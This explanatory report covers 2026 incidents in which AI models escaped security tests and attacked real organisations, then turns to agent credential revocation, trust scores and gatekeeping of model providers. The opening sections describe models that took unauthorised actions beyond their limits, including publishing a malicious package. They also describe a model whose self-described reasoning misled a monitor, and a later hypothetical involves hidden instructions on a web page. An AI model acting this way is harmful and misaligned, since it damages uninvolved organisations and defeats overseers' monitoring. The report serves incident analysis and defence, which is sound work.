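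### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all such tests that same day and had found three cases among 141,006 test runs by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

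In each case, the testers had asked a model to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's computers and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

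In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, as it reported in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Symantec also undercounted its test certificates at first, but Google could correct that count from the public logs, whereas only Anthropic could correct its own count.

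Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google and Meta also said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at the leading AI companies think there may have been hundreds or thousands of such escapes over the summer.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that it blamed the faulty test set-up more than the models' own inclinations. The models had written in their reasoning that the internet they could see was simulated, and Anthropic largely took this at face value.

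In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on the models' own statements. It now attributed the incidents to the set-up and to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

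The new explanation rests largely on experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said the system was real after only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and changed what it saw. When they added evidence that the systems were real, the model said they might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without this evidence. When the researchers told it that it was on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

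This counts strongly against the theory that Mythos 5 caused harm only because it had been misled. It doesn't clear the people who set up the test. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits, and the researchers found that saying so made a large difference:

| When the model received a reminder of the limits | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before its next action | 90% |
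| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Never | 0% |

Mythos 5 had a fault that better instructions would have partly hidden. Operators who write a rule only once, at the start of a long session, may get much less protection than they expect.

The set-up is probably more to blame for Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

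The July explanation was more flattering to Anthropic. The September account is more credible partly because it goes against the company's commercial interest. But AI models classified most of the results, rewording a question often changed a model's answer, and the edited transcripts could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. DigiNotar's investigators could not trust logs that the intruder could edit. People investigating an agent need to be just as cautious about its explanation of its own conduct, even if nobody has tampered with it.

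### Why one copy's conduct counts against the others

Every copy of a model version runs on the same set of numbers, learned in training. Two copies can behave differently because they have different instructions, have read different things, or have made different random choices among possible next words. But if training produced a bad tendency, every copy has it, so a company that catches one copy doing something harmful has reason to examine all of them.

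Anthropic tested this with a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30%. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. That time the testers had connected it deliberately, so a mistaken belief that it was offline could not explain its actions.

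Good behaviour by one copy of a model is weak evidence that other copies will behave well. In July, Anthropic cited the research model that stopped its attack as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran the episode, the model continued the attack in most reruns.

Shared tendencies don't make every copy of a model equally dangerous. These models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its public products, and they had instructions to break into something. Anthropic found that one of those safeguards, the filter on its Claude Fable 5 model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A copy of the same model that summarises invoices, with the safeguards on and no internet access, may have the same tendencies but hardly any opportunity to act on them.

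### What Anthropic suspended, and who let it resume

Anthropic suspended activities rather than a model version. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside firms' security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks, it also paused some of the riskier exercises it uses in training. On 31 August, outside partners still had access to Mythos 5 without the safeguards, and Anthropic was writing rules for those partners. Suspending only some activities resembles Microsoft's practice of distrusting a root certificate for one purpose while trusting it for others.

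Pausing testing was defensible, because the danger came from combining a capable model, a task that involved attacking, and an open connection. But by September Anthropic had found a fault in Mythos 5 itself, and a pause in testing does not address that fault in other places where the model runs without safeguards.

Anthropic also set the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. It restarted its own tests after adding a program that watches for attempts to escape, blocks them before they happen and alerts a person. Outside testers had to accept several new practices:

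- cut off internet access by default, and check this before every test
- confirm that the exercise can be solved, because models that get stuck look for other routes
- state what is off limits as an instruction, such as "do not use the internet", instead of as a claim that there is none
- monitor the model as it works, and end the test if it goes out of bounds

Some of the training exercises were still on hold at the end of August, awaiting manual review or a better monitor.

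These conditions are sensible, and an outsider could check whether a tester follows them. But Anthropic could decide on its own that they were sufficient, whereas a distrusted CA has to persuade a root program before it can return.

### Advice from NIST, NSA and CISA

The three agencies published their guidance on 16 October 2026. It contains ten practices, all voluntary, for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. (The agencies call AI "super intelligence", which Johnson describes as the government's now-preferred term.)

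The guidance asks organisations to collect, retain and analyse evidence while they respond to an incident, alongside shutting down the unwanted activity. They should already have agreed how to recognise an incident and score its severity, and should have a channel through which outsiders can report one. Such a channel would not have helped the victims in Anthropic's case, who did not know that anything had happened.

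Before an agent resumes work, the organisation should verify and strengthen the agent's containment. Johnson adds that senior executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should decide only after hearing the risks. This makes the executives accountable, but they work for the company that wants to restart the project.

The agencies list three separate notification duties: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It makes sense to separate them because a victim needs technical details immediately to secure its systems, while the public can wait for a version that doesn't help other attackers. Anthropic told the victims three days after it identified the incidents, and the public three days after that.

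The guidance also recommends outside auditors and warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

The guidance does not settle who should act when an agent has both an operator and a provider. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people, lists both evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

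### What an outsider can check

CAs have to report every breach publicly on Bugzilla, but incident reporting in AI usually means something different. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a formal notification to a designated authority, typically one-way, from industry to government.

New laws in California and New York follow that pattern. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines are not slow by the standards of CAs, but the laws differ from CA rules in what must be reported and who can read the reports. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident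 only if it causes death or injury, so it probably did not require Anthropic to report its break-ins on that ground. It also exempts the reports from California's public-records law.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report on a faulty certificate contains little that is private because the certificate was already public, but a transcript of an agent's work may include a victim's passwords and customer data, as well as instructions for repeating the attack. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld the others to protect the organisations concerned.

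Outsiders can use that transcript to check Anthropic's quotations and judge the model's reasoning for themselves. The repository's operators can confirm when the malicious package appeared and that it was removed within about an hour. The victims can look for traces in their own systems. But nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that its search of 481 million transcripts missed nothing, because agents' actions don't go into public logs the way certificates do.

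METR may be able to check more. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. This arrangement is much closer to an investigation than to a CA's annual audit, although it depends on the consent of the company being investigated.

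A public report could be useful without the transcript. It could give the dates of discovery and notification, the model version, the numbers of runs searched and affected, the suspected cause, what the company suspended, and what it required before resuming. Anthropic volunteered most of this information. A law could require it for incidents that injure nobody, since most early warnings will come from them.

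### Forty false orders

A hypothetical hotel chain uses AI agents to buy supplies through an online marketplace. Over 20 days, one agent places 40 orders that nobody at the chain wanted. The marketplace can end a session, block the agent, suspend the chain's account or refuse every agent that runs on the same model version. It needs different evidence for each of these actions.

- **Session:** the marketplace's log shows 40 orders, but the hotel's log shows that its agent placed none of them. Someone has probably stolen the credential, so the marketplace should end the thief's sessions and cancel it. If the agent did place the orders but an employee had asked for them, ending that employee's sessions is enough.
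- **Agent:** every false order followed a visit to one supplier's page, which contained hidden instructions. When investigators rerun the sessions without that text, the orders disappear. A wrong stock level in this agent's settings would also justify a block, until the hotel corrects it.
- **Operator account:** the hotel's other agents have the same wrong settings, or the hotel refuses to fix them.
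- **Model version:** agents belonging to unrelated companies place similar orders. Reruns with correct settings and clean pages still produce them, while a different model in the same set-up does not.

Because the hotel has a motive to blame the model and the provider has a motive to blame the hotel's settings, the marketplace should compare logs held by different parties. Ideally, someone other than the hotel or the provider would do the reruns.

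It may also have to act before the results arrive. Suppose each agent places 50 genuine orders a day, and delaying one costs $5. An agent with the fault also places two false orders a day, each costing $500. These figures and the numbers of agents below are invented.

| Level | Agents stopped | Daily cost of stopping them | Daily harm if they have the fault and keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | $250 | $1,000 |
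| Operator account | 20 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Model version | 2,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |

If the cause was a stolen credential, blocking the model version wastes half a million dollars a day and doesn't stop the thief unless the marketplace also cancels the credential. If the model was at fault, blocking one agent leaves the other 1,999 placing false orders.

Let p be the chance that a group of agents has the fault, C the daily cost of stopping the group and H the daily harm if it does have the fault. Stopping the group is worthwhile when

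p × H > C, or p > C / H

Here C / H is 25% at every level, because both the cost and the harm grow with the number of agents, but p changes. The marketplace can be nearly certain that something is wrong with the agent that placed the orders, but it may start with only a 10% suspicion of the model. Because 10% is below 25%, that suspicion doesn't justify blocking 2,000 agents.

Now an unrelated company reports the same kind of false orders. Suppose there is a 60% chance of such a report if the model is at fault, and a 2% chance if it isn't. The suspicion rises to

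(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 77%

One report from a second operator is enough to justify a block, because the two companies have little in common except the model. A second complaint about the same hotel would have given the marketplace much weaker evidence that the model was at fault.

Reruns can lower the suspicion again. About 4% of a faulty agent's orders are false. If the model caused false orders at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent test orders would be about 2%. However, the tests must closely resemble the real work. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in its simulations only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

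Having a person at the hotel approve each order would be cheaper than a block. At $1 per approval, it would cost about $50 a day for each agent. If the checks catch every false order, they are worthwhile once p passes about 5%. The marketplace could therefore require approval for every agent on the suspected model while its suspicion is still at 10%, and block them all only if the second report arrives.

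This calculation works only if money can make up for the harm. If the agents were ordering medicines for hospitals, a false order might use up stock that a patient needed, and a block might be just as dangerous because it could delay a genuine order. The marketplace would then have more reason to require approval early and less reason to use either extreme.

Missing records make a wider block more likely. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they can't establish the scope of an AI incident. In this example, if the hotel can't show what its agent read or which settings it used, the marketplace can't tell whether a bad page or a bad configuration caused the problem, and may have to suspend all 20 agents. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to keep complete logs, preferably with a copy that the agent can't alter.

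## Revoking an agent's credentials

Suppose the marketplace in the previous example decides to block the hotel chain's purchasing agent. The marketplace can immediately close the agent's account on its own site. But the agent may also hold a key to the hotel's stock database, a token for its email and a login at a payment company. Each came from a different issuer, so the hotel has to cancel them one by one, and some may keep working for a while after they are cancelled.

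### What agents present, and how to cancel it

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service gives a customer, whose software includes it in every request. The service cancels a key by deleting it from its records, and the next request that uses it fails. But according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, a key doesn't prove who is using it and usually gives broad access. Cancelling a key that five agents share stops all five, and if a thief has copied a key, the service can't tell the thief from the agent.

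According to NIST, people commonly give an agent their own password. This makes revocation even harder, because the service may have no record of the agent. To shut the agent out, the person has to change the password everywhere they use it.

OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. Once the person agrees, an authorisation server issues an access token, which the agent presents to the service. The server often also issues a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token stops the renewals, but the current access token may keep working. Some services check each token with the authorisation server, so they reject a cancelled token immediately. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time themselves, which is faster but means they accept a cancelled token until it expires. An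 extension called DPoP requires the agent to prove with each request that it holds a matching private key, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

Companies often use SPIFFE to identify programs on their own systems. An issuing server confirms where a program is running and gives it a short-lived certificate that renews automatically. To revoke the program's identity, an administrator deletes its registration and lets the last certificate expire.

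Web Bot Auth is meant for agents that visit other people's websites. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The operator can withdraw the key by removing it, although a website may keep using a saved copy for a time. A website that no longer trusts the operator can also block the key.

A verifiable credential is a signed statement, such as "this agent buys supplies for this hotel", that an agent can show to anyone. The issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, but whoever checks the credential has to consult that list.

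| Credential | Who can cancel it | What may survive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The service | Nothing at that service | Each service has its own system |
| OAuth token | The authorisation server | A token checked offline, until it expires | Standard, with newer extensions in draft |
| SPIFFE certificate | The company running the agent | The current certificate, until it expires | Open specification, with free software |
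| Web Bot Auth key | The operator | Saved copies of the key | Draft |
| Verifiable credential | The issuer | Acceptance by anyone who doesn't check the list | Standard, but with few issuers for agents |
| Provider account | The model provider | All the agent's other credentials | Product feature |

Banning the account, the last row of the table, is probably the most common way to stop a harmful agent today, because a provider can do it without an agreed standard or anyone else's help. The agent's next request to the model fails, so the agent can't choose its next action. But the operator can connect the same software to another company's model, or to one on its own computers, and keep using the same database key. A ban can also be too broad, since it stops every agent on the account.

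### NIST's questions and advice

In the February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. They asked the public basic questions: what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

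The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. Companies use SCIM to create and remove accounts across many systems, and it might let the hotel cancel an agent's identity in several places at once. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, already uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation.

The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. This order is sensible because a company can see its own agents and control the systems they use, but it doesn't help the marketplace, whose agents all belong to other people.

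NIST (2026) published final guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens on 15 September. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that CISA issued them jointly. On 27 October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the follow-up promised in the August blog post on the principles needed for durable agent identity. These documents are all advisory. The concept paper is a draft about a possible project, the token guidelines are final but aren't specific to agents, and the design tenets are a post on NIST's blog.

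### Extending existing standards

NIST thinks that agents mostly raise old problems, such as shared passwords and excessive access, and that existing standards are the right foundation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) also favours extending existing systems, but stresses that they currently fit agents badly because they assume long-lived human accounts, while an agent may exist briefly and act for many users at once. The coalition would therefore give each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to claims that others can verify.

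The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, argued in its reply to NIST that many of the risks come from "failures of trust governance" rather than from token formats or encryption. These failures include improvised lists of approved parties and weak ways of revoking access. If the Foundation is right, a new kind of certificate would solve only a small part of the problem.

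One reader of NIST's August post objected that identity systems can't simply be extended to agents, because permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. The hotel's agent had permission to place its 40 unwanted orders. Narrower permissions, such as a cap on order size, would have limited the damage, but no identity system could have identified which orders were unwanted.

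### A trust score that rises and falls

*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a new certificate system for agents. Raza Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it in April as an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Anyone may submit such a draft. This one did not have the IETF's endorsement and was due to expire on 10 October 2026 unless renewed, according to its status page.

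Sharif argues that certificates are too coarse for agents because they are either valid or revoked, whereas a new agent from an unknown company should get less trust than one with a long record of good work. He also objects that lists of revoked certificates are often hours old, while an agent can take thousands of actions a minute.

Under his design, each agent gets a certificate that lasts an hour by default and carries a score from 0 to 100. The issuing CA works out the first score from five things:

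- the strength of the evidence about the agent's identity (up to 30 points)
- the organisation's reputation (up to 20)
- the agent's past record (up to 20)
- evidence about which model it runs on (up to 15)
- evidence about its code (up to 15)

Services then report on the agent's conduct. A successful operation adds 0.5 to 2 points to the agent's score, a policy breach subtracts 10 to 25, and a security incident resets the score to zero. Each service sets its own minimum score. An agent needs at least 60 for sensitive operations and 80 for financial ones, and below 20 it gets no access.

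The score also decays if no good reports arrive:

current score = last score − decay rate × hours elapsed

The score can't fall below zero. Sharif calls this "soft revocation", because an inactive agent gradually loses access without anyone cancelling its certificate.

Graded trust would let the marketplace restrict a suspect agent to small orders while it investigates, instead of choosing between doing nothing and blocking it. Browser makers also found intermediate penalties useful, such as the distrust-after date.

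But decay penalises idle agents as well as misbehaving ones. At Sharif's example rate of two points an hour, an agent with a score of 80 that finishes work on Friday evening would reach zero on Sunday morning. A bad report may also take effect slowly. When a score changes by more than 10 points, the CA is supposed to issue a new certificate, but the old one stays valid until it expires. An agent whose score has dropped from 80 to 30 could keep presenting its old certificate, with the score of 80, for up to an hour by default and up to a day at the longest lifetime that Sharif recommends. The CA is supposed to revoke the old certificate only if the score falls below 20, so demotions to the intermediate grades take the longest to take effect.

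### Gaming, secrecy and appeals

An operator could inflate its agent's score by arranging good reports. To prevent this, Sharif recommends that no single service be able to move a score by more than 15 points, and that the CA investigate any rise of more than 20 points in a day. An operator that secretly controlled four services could still add 60 points within those limits by spreading the reports over three days. Another rule forbids a score above the agent's previous peak, less any penalties. Read literally, that would stop operators from inflating a new agent's score, but it would also prevent honest new agents from ever raising theirs.

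In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "Sybil attack" for this kind of deception, in which one party pretends to be many. They add that language models give too much weight to praise and too little to criticism when summarising what agents report about one another. They know of no reputation system in use that deals with both problems.

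The scores would also be hard to understand. Sharif's certificates can name the method used to calculate the score, but they don't have to, and he leaves the system for reporting conduct to another document. A service that rejects an agent with a score of 58 can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or just had little activity that afternoon.

The draft also provides no way to appeal. DarkMatter, by contrast, was able to appeal to Mozilla, which rejected the appeal in writing. A service can reduce an agent's score to zero by reporting a security incident, and Sharif doesn't explain how this fits with the 15-point limit. A competitor could use such a report to shut an agent out of every service that relies on the score.

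These objections apply most strongly to a single score shared across services, and much less to each service limiting what an agent can do on its own site. Sharif's certificates can also carry specific limits, such as a maximum spend per transaction, and those seem more useful than the score. An operator can understand a $500 limit, check whether the service applied it correctly and argue for a higher one.

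### When is a revocation complete?

Revoking any of these credentials can fail to stop an agent if the cancellation doesn't reach every place that accepts the credential. Companies often put a gateway between agents and tools, which is a program that decides whether to let each request through. The gateway may save its earlier decisions to avoid checking with the issuer every time.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

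| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a signed message |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has blocked the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5 | None of the agent's later requests has changed anything during a set period |

They argue that nobody should call a revocation complete before C5. Their proof compares two cases in which the records up to C3 are identical. In the first, every gateway then blocks the agent. In the second, one gateway never gets the instruction and lets a request through. Someone who sees only the records up to C3 has to give the same answer in both cases and so can't reliably tell success from failure.

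After the revocation message arrives, each gateway has to install the block and return a receipt that identifies both the gateway and the revocation. Somebody also has to check the tools themselves, because a gateway might report a block that isn't working. If a receipt arrives late, the record of anything the agent did in the meantime remains.

The researchers tested this on 16 rented servers. Keycloak, a free identity server, sent revocations to two receivers, each of which passed them to four gateways. The gateways controlled access to a file store and a database. The researchers then broke only the connection between the second receiver and its gateways, and replayed 225 requests from a revoked agent. The second receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation every time, but its gateways let through all 112 requests assigned to them, each of which created a file or a database entry.

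The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 more on a second set of servers. The gateways blocked every request when the connection was working. The failure rate of about 50% does not measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had assigned half of the requests to the gateways they cut off. Keycloak's records did not show that the connection was broken.

The researchers also tested revocation on a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly weak model. The agent attempted ten tasks, twice under each condition, and they revoked its access after it first used a tool. When the revocation reached every gateway, the agent made 31 more requests, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation stopped at the receivers, the agent made 344 more requests. All of them got through, and 145 changed a file or the database.

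The two totals aren't directly comparable, because an agent behaves differently after a refusal. The tested agent succeeded in only 4 of its 60 task runs, so the test shows what a revoked agent can still do but not how well it would do it. A stronger model might also respond to refusals by trying to get access another way. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

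Sending the message by a second route may not help. In another test, the receiver successfully collected revocations itself instead of waiting for them. But once a receiver had acknowledged a message, Keycloak treated it as delivered and no longer offered it for collection. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping a revocation open until the gateways' receipts arrive.

The method needs a complete list of gateways, which is realistic inside one company, but the marketplace could never list every service that might accept the hotel's agent. Alternatively, a gateway could refuse requests unless it has recently received confirmation that the agent's authority is still valid. This is hard-fail again, so a broken connection would stop legitimate agents too.

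### Ten minutes or thirty?

Agents often pass part of their authority to other agents, which creates a delegation chain. Suppose a traveller authorises a planning agent, which authorises a booking agent, which authorises a payment agent. Each agent gets a token that lasts ten minutes. Every party in the chain, including the servers that issue new tokens, checks tokens offline.

1. At 12:00 the planning agent gets a token that expires at 12:10. A moment later the traveller changes her mind and revokes it.
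2. Just before 12:10 the planning agent uses its token, which still passes the offline check, to get one for the booking agent. This token expires at 12:20.
3. Just before 12:20 the booking agent gets a token for the payment agent, which expires at 12:30.

The traveller's authority therefore remains valid for almost 30 minutes after she revokes it, although no token lasts more than ten. With a chain of n tokens that each last L minutes, authority can last up to n × L minutes after it is revoked.

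The simplest remedy is a rule that no token may outlast the one it came from. The booking and payment agents' tokens then also expire at 12:10. The limit is L minutes, however long the chain is. For an agent that makes 1,000 requests a minute, the rule cuts the maximum number of requests after revocation from 30,000 to 10,000.

A second remedy is to check the issuer's records each time an agent passes on its authority. The planning agent's request just before 12:10 would then fail. Tokens issued just before the revocation could still last ten minutes, so the limit stays the same. But the check only works if the issuers can reach one another, and a chain may run through several companies. A limit on expiry works even if the issuers never communicate, because the parent's expiry time is in the token.

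A drawback of the limit is that a token may expire before the agent finishes its task. If the planning agent calls the booking agent at 12:09, the booking agent gets a token that lasts one minute, and the agent may have to go back up the chain for a new one.

Sharif's draft lets a "child" certificate outlast its parent and doesn't explain why, although the child can't exceed the parent's capabilities, spending limit, scope or trust score. If someone revokes the parent, the CA must revoke all its descendants, and its online status service should show this within a second. This protects services that check with the CA, but not those that rely on expiry, which Sharif describes as the main way of ending an agent's authority. He recommends that a chain go no more than five steps beyond the first agent. Even within that limit, six one-hour certificates, each issued just before the previous one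 expires, could stretch one hour of authority to almost six.

### Work already in progress

A revoked credential stops the next request, but it may not stop work that an earlier request started. If the payment agent begins a batch of transfers one second before its token expires, the bank's computer may carry on without checking the token again. Suppose the batch takes 20 minutes:

| Rule for new tokens | Last token expires | Last transfer finishes |
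|---|---|---|
| They can outlast the parent | 30 minutes after revocation | 50 minutes |
| They expire with the parent | 10 minutes after revocation | 30 minutes |

With the expiry limit in place, the batch accounts for 20 of the 30 minutes of delay. Shortening token lifetimes to one minute would reduce the total only to 21 minutes. Rechecking the agent's authority before each transfer would reduce it much further.

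Stopping halfway can also do harm. A traveller whose agent has paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel may want it to finish, while someone whose agent is sending money to a thief wants it to stop immediately. Liu and colleagues suggest pausing new requests until the receipts arrive, checking each request with the issuer, or ending the affected parts of the task, but they don't recommend one response for every case. An operator should choose in advance for each kind of task, and whoever revokes a credential needs a list of unfinished work as well as a list of tokens.

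### Returning under a new name

Even a perfect revocation applies only to the revoked identity. The hotel could open a new marketplace account the next day and connect the same agent to it. Reid and colleagues write that without reliable identities, an agent can break its promises and then present itself as a different agent. A distrusted CA couldn't do this, because it would have to apply publicly for a new root.

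New agent identities can cost almost nothing. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, which security researchers traced to only about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 agents each. Some of those people may have had good reasons for running many agents, but banning their agents one at a time would hardly have inconvenienced them.

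The report's main remedy is to tie every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that a service can tell when a new agent belongs to someone it has already banned. It also suggests limiting each person to one basic credential from which all their agents' identities derive. Checking people's documents, phone numbers or payment cards is hard on a large scale and would create a record of whose agents do what. Services can also look for new accounts that behave like banned ones, though they may flag an honest newcomer by mistake.

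In a second draft, Sharif defines an agent's identity as non-transferable. In principle, this would prevent operators from selling an identity with a good reputation, but they could still abandon one with a bad reputation.

Low starting limits make a new name less valuable to a banned operator. If the marketplace lets new accounts place only small orders for their first month, the operator loses a month of normal trading each time it returns. This is the best argument for graded trust, and the limits don't require services to share a score. They also restrict honest newcomers, and they won't deter an attacker who can do enough damage with small orders.

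### Agents that run for months

Short-lived credentials suit an agent that exists for a few minutes. Reid and colleagues point out that such credentials work much worse for agents that run indefinitely, because someone has to keep reissuing them. Under Sharif's recommendations, an agent with a one-hour certificate renews it every 30 minutes, or 1,440 times in a 30-day month. If the issuer is unavailable for more than half an hour, agents begin to lose access, possibly in the middle of a task.

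Frequent renewal gives the issuer regular chances to stop an agent, but the issuer must first learn of a reason to do so. A system that renews automatically will keep renewing a harmful agent's certificate until somebody complains to the right issuer.

Reid and colleagues warn that copies of an agent could keep running after its operator believes it has shut them down. If the copies share one credential, cancelling it stops them all from using the service it gives access to. If each copy has obtained its own, the operator has to find every credential, which is a good reason to limit how many an agent can create.

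### No Let's Encrypt for agents

The marketplace could avoid much of this trouble if agents carried credentials from issuers that everyone recognised. The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but Reid and colleagues found that no issuer is trusted widely enough to make the credentials meaningful. Companies that run agent platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but they have no reason to do so for agents they don't control. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer has no comparable issuer.

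Even the US government did not yet have a unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies in August 2026, according to Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Reid and colleagues write that AI agents lack a credential issuer comparable to Let's Encrypt. They think no single organisation has the standing or the funding to fill that role. They suggest that a standards body might do so with government money, but none has.

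The comparison with Let's Encrypt is useful, but it understates how hard it would be to issue credentials to agents. Let's Encrypt could join browser makers' existing lists of trusted CAs, but an issuer for agents would have no such list to join. Let's Encrypt also checks only who controls a domain. An issuer for agents would have to decide whether to certify an agent's operator, model, permissions or conduct, all of which are harder to check than control of a domain.

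It could start with the operator's domain, as Web Bot Auth does. The marketplace would then know that an agent came from the hotel's domain and could block the whole domain. This wouldn't show that the agent was safe, and a dishonest operator could buy another domain for a few dollars. But the approach would work for established companies, which can't easily abandon a name their customers know.

Payment companies may have more success within payments. Mastercard launched a system in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop and the banks involved in a purchase recognise that an agent made it, and Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe have introduced similar systems. A card network already has contracts with the banks on both sides of a purchase, so it can set common rules and enforce a block across its own network. It can't stop an agent from reading email, editing a database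 or paying through a rival.

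## Withdrawing trust from a model provider

A card network can stop one agent from making payments, but the company whose model runs the agent can continue operating. The same model may also be sorting claims for an insurer or running thousands of other agents. If the provider stops deserving trust, there is no list of trusted providers to remove it from, though several kinds of organisation can each cut off part of its business.

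### Who could act as a gatekeeper

| Candidate | What it can withhold | Whom that reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web infrastructure firms | Access to the websites they protect | Agents that browse those sites | Work that needs no browsing |
| Cloud platforms | Computing power and a place in their catalogues of models | Businesses that get the model through that cloud | Customers of other clouds |
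| App stores | The provider's app | People who want to install it | Websites and business software |
| Payment networks | Card payments | Subscribers, and so the provider's income | Free users and companies that pay by bank transfer |
| Large buyers | Their own contracts and often their suppliers' | Staff and contractors | Everyone else |
| Regulators | Permission to offer the model in their territory | Providers and businesses there | Other countries and copies already downloaded |

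Cloud platforms are the closest equivalent to root programs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell access to models from several providers, and any of them could drop a model for all its customers at once. But it would be hard for them to be impartial, because they develop their own models and have invested in other providers. Google has a milder conflict of interest as both a CA and a judge of CAs.

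App stores can act quickly, but users can still reach a provider's models in other ways. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, to suspend new downloads of its app. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later. A payment network could reduce a provider's income more, but it has little expertise in models and would have to rely on someone else's findings.

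The most instructive cases so far involve a web infrastructure firm and a very large buyer.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Cloudflare stands between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks and unwanted automated traffic. It keeps a list of "verified bots", programs that identify themselves honestly and follow its rules. In August 2025 it delisted Perplexity, a company whose AI answers questions by searching the web.

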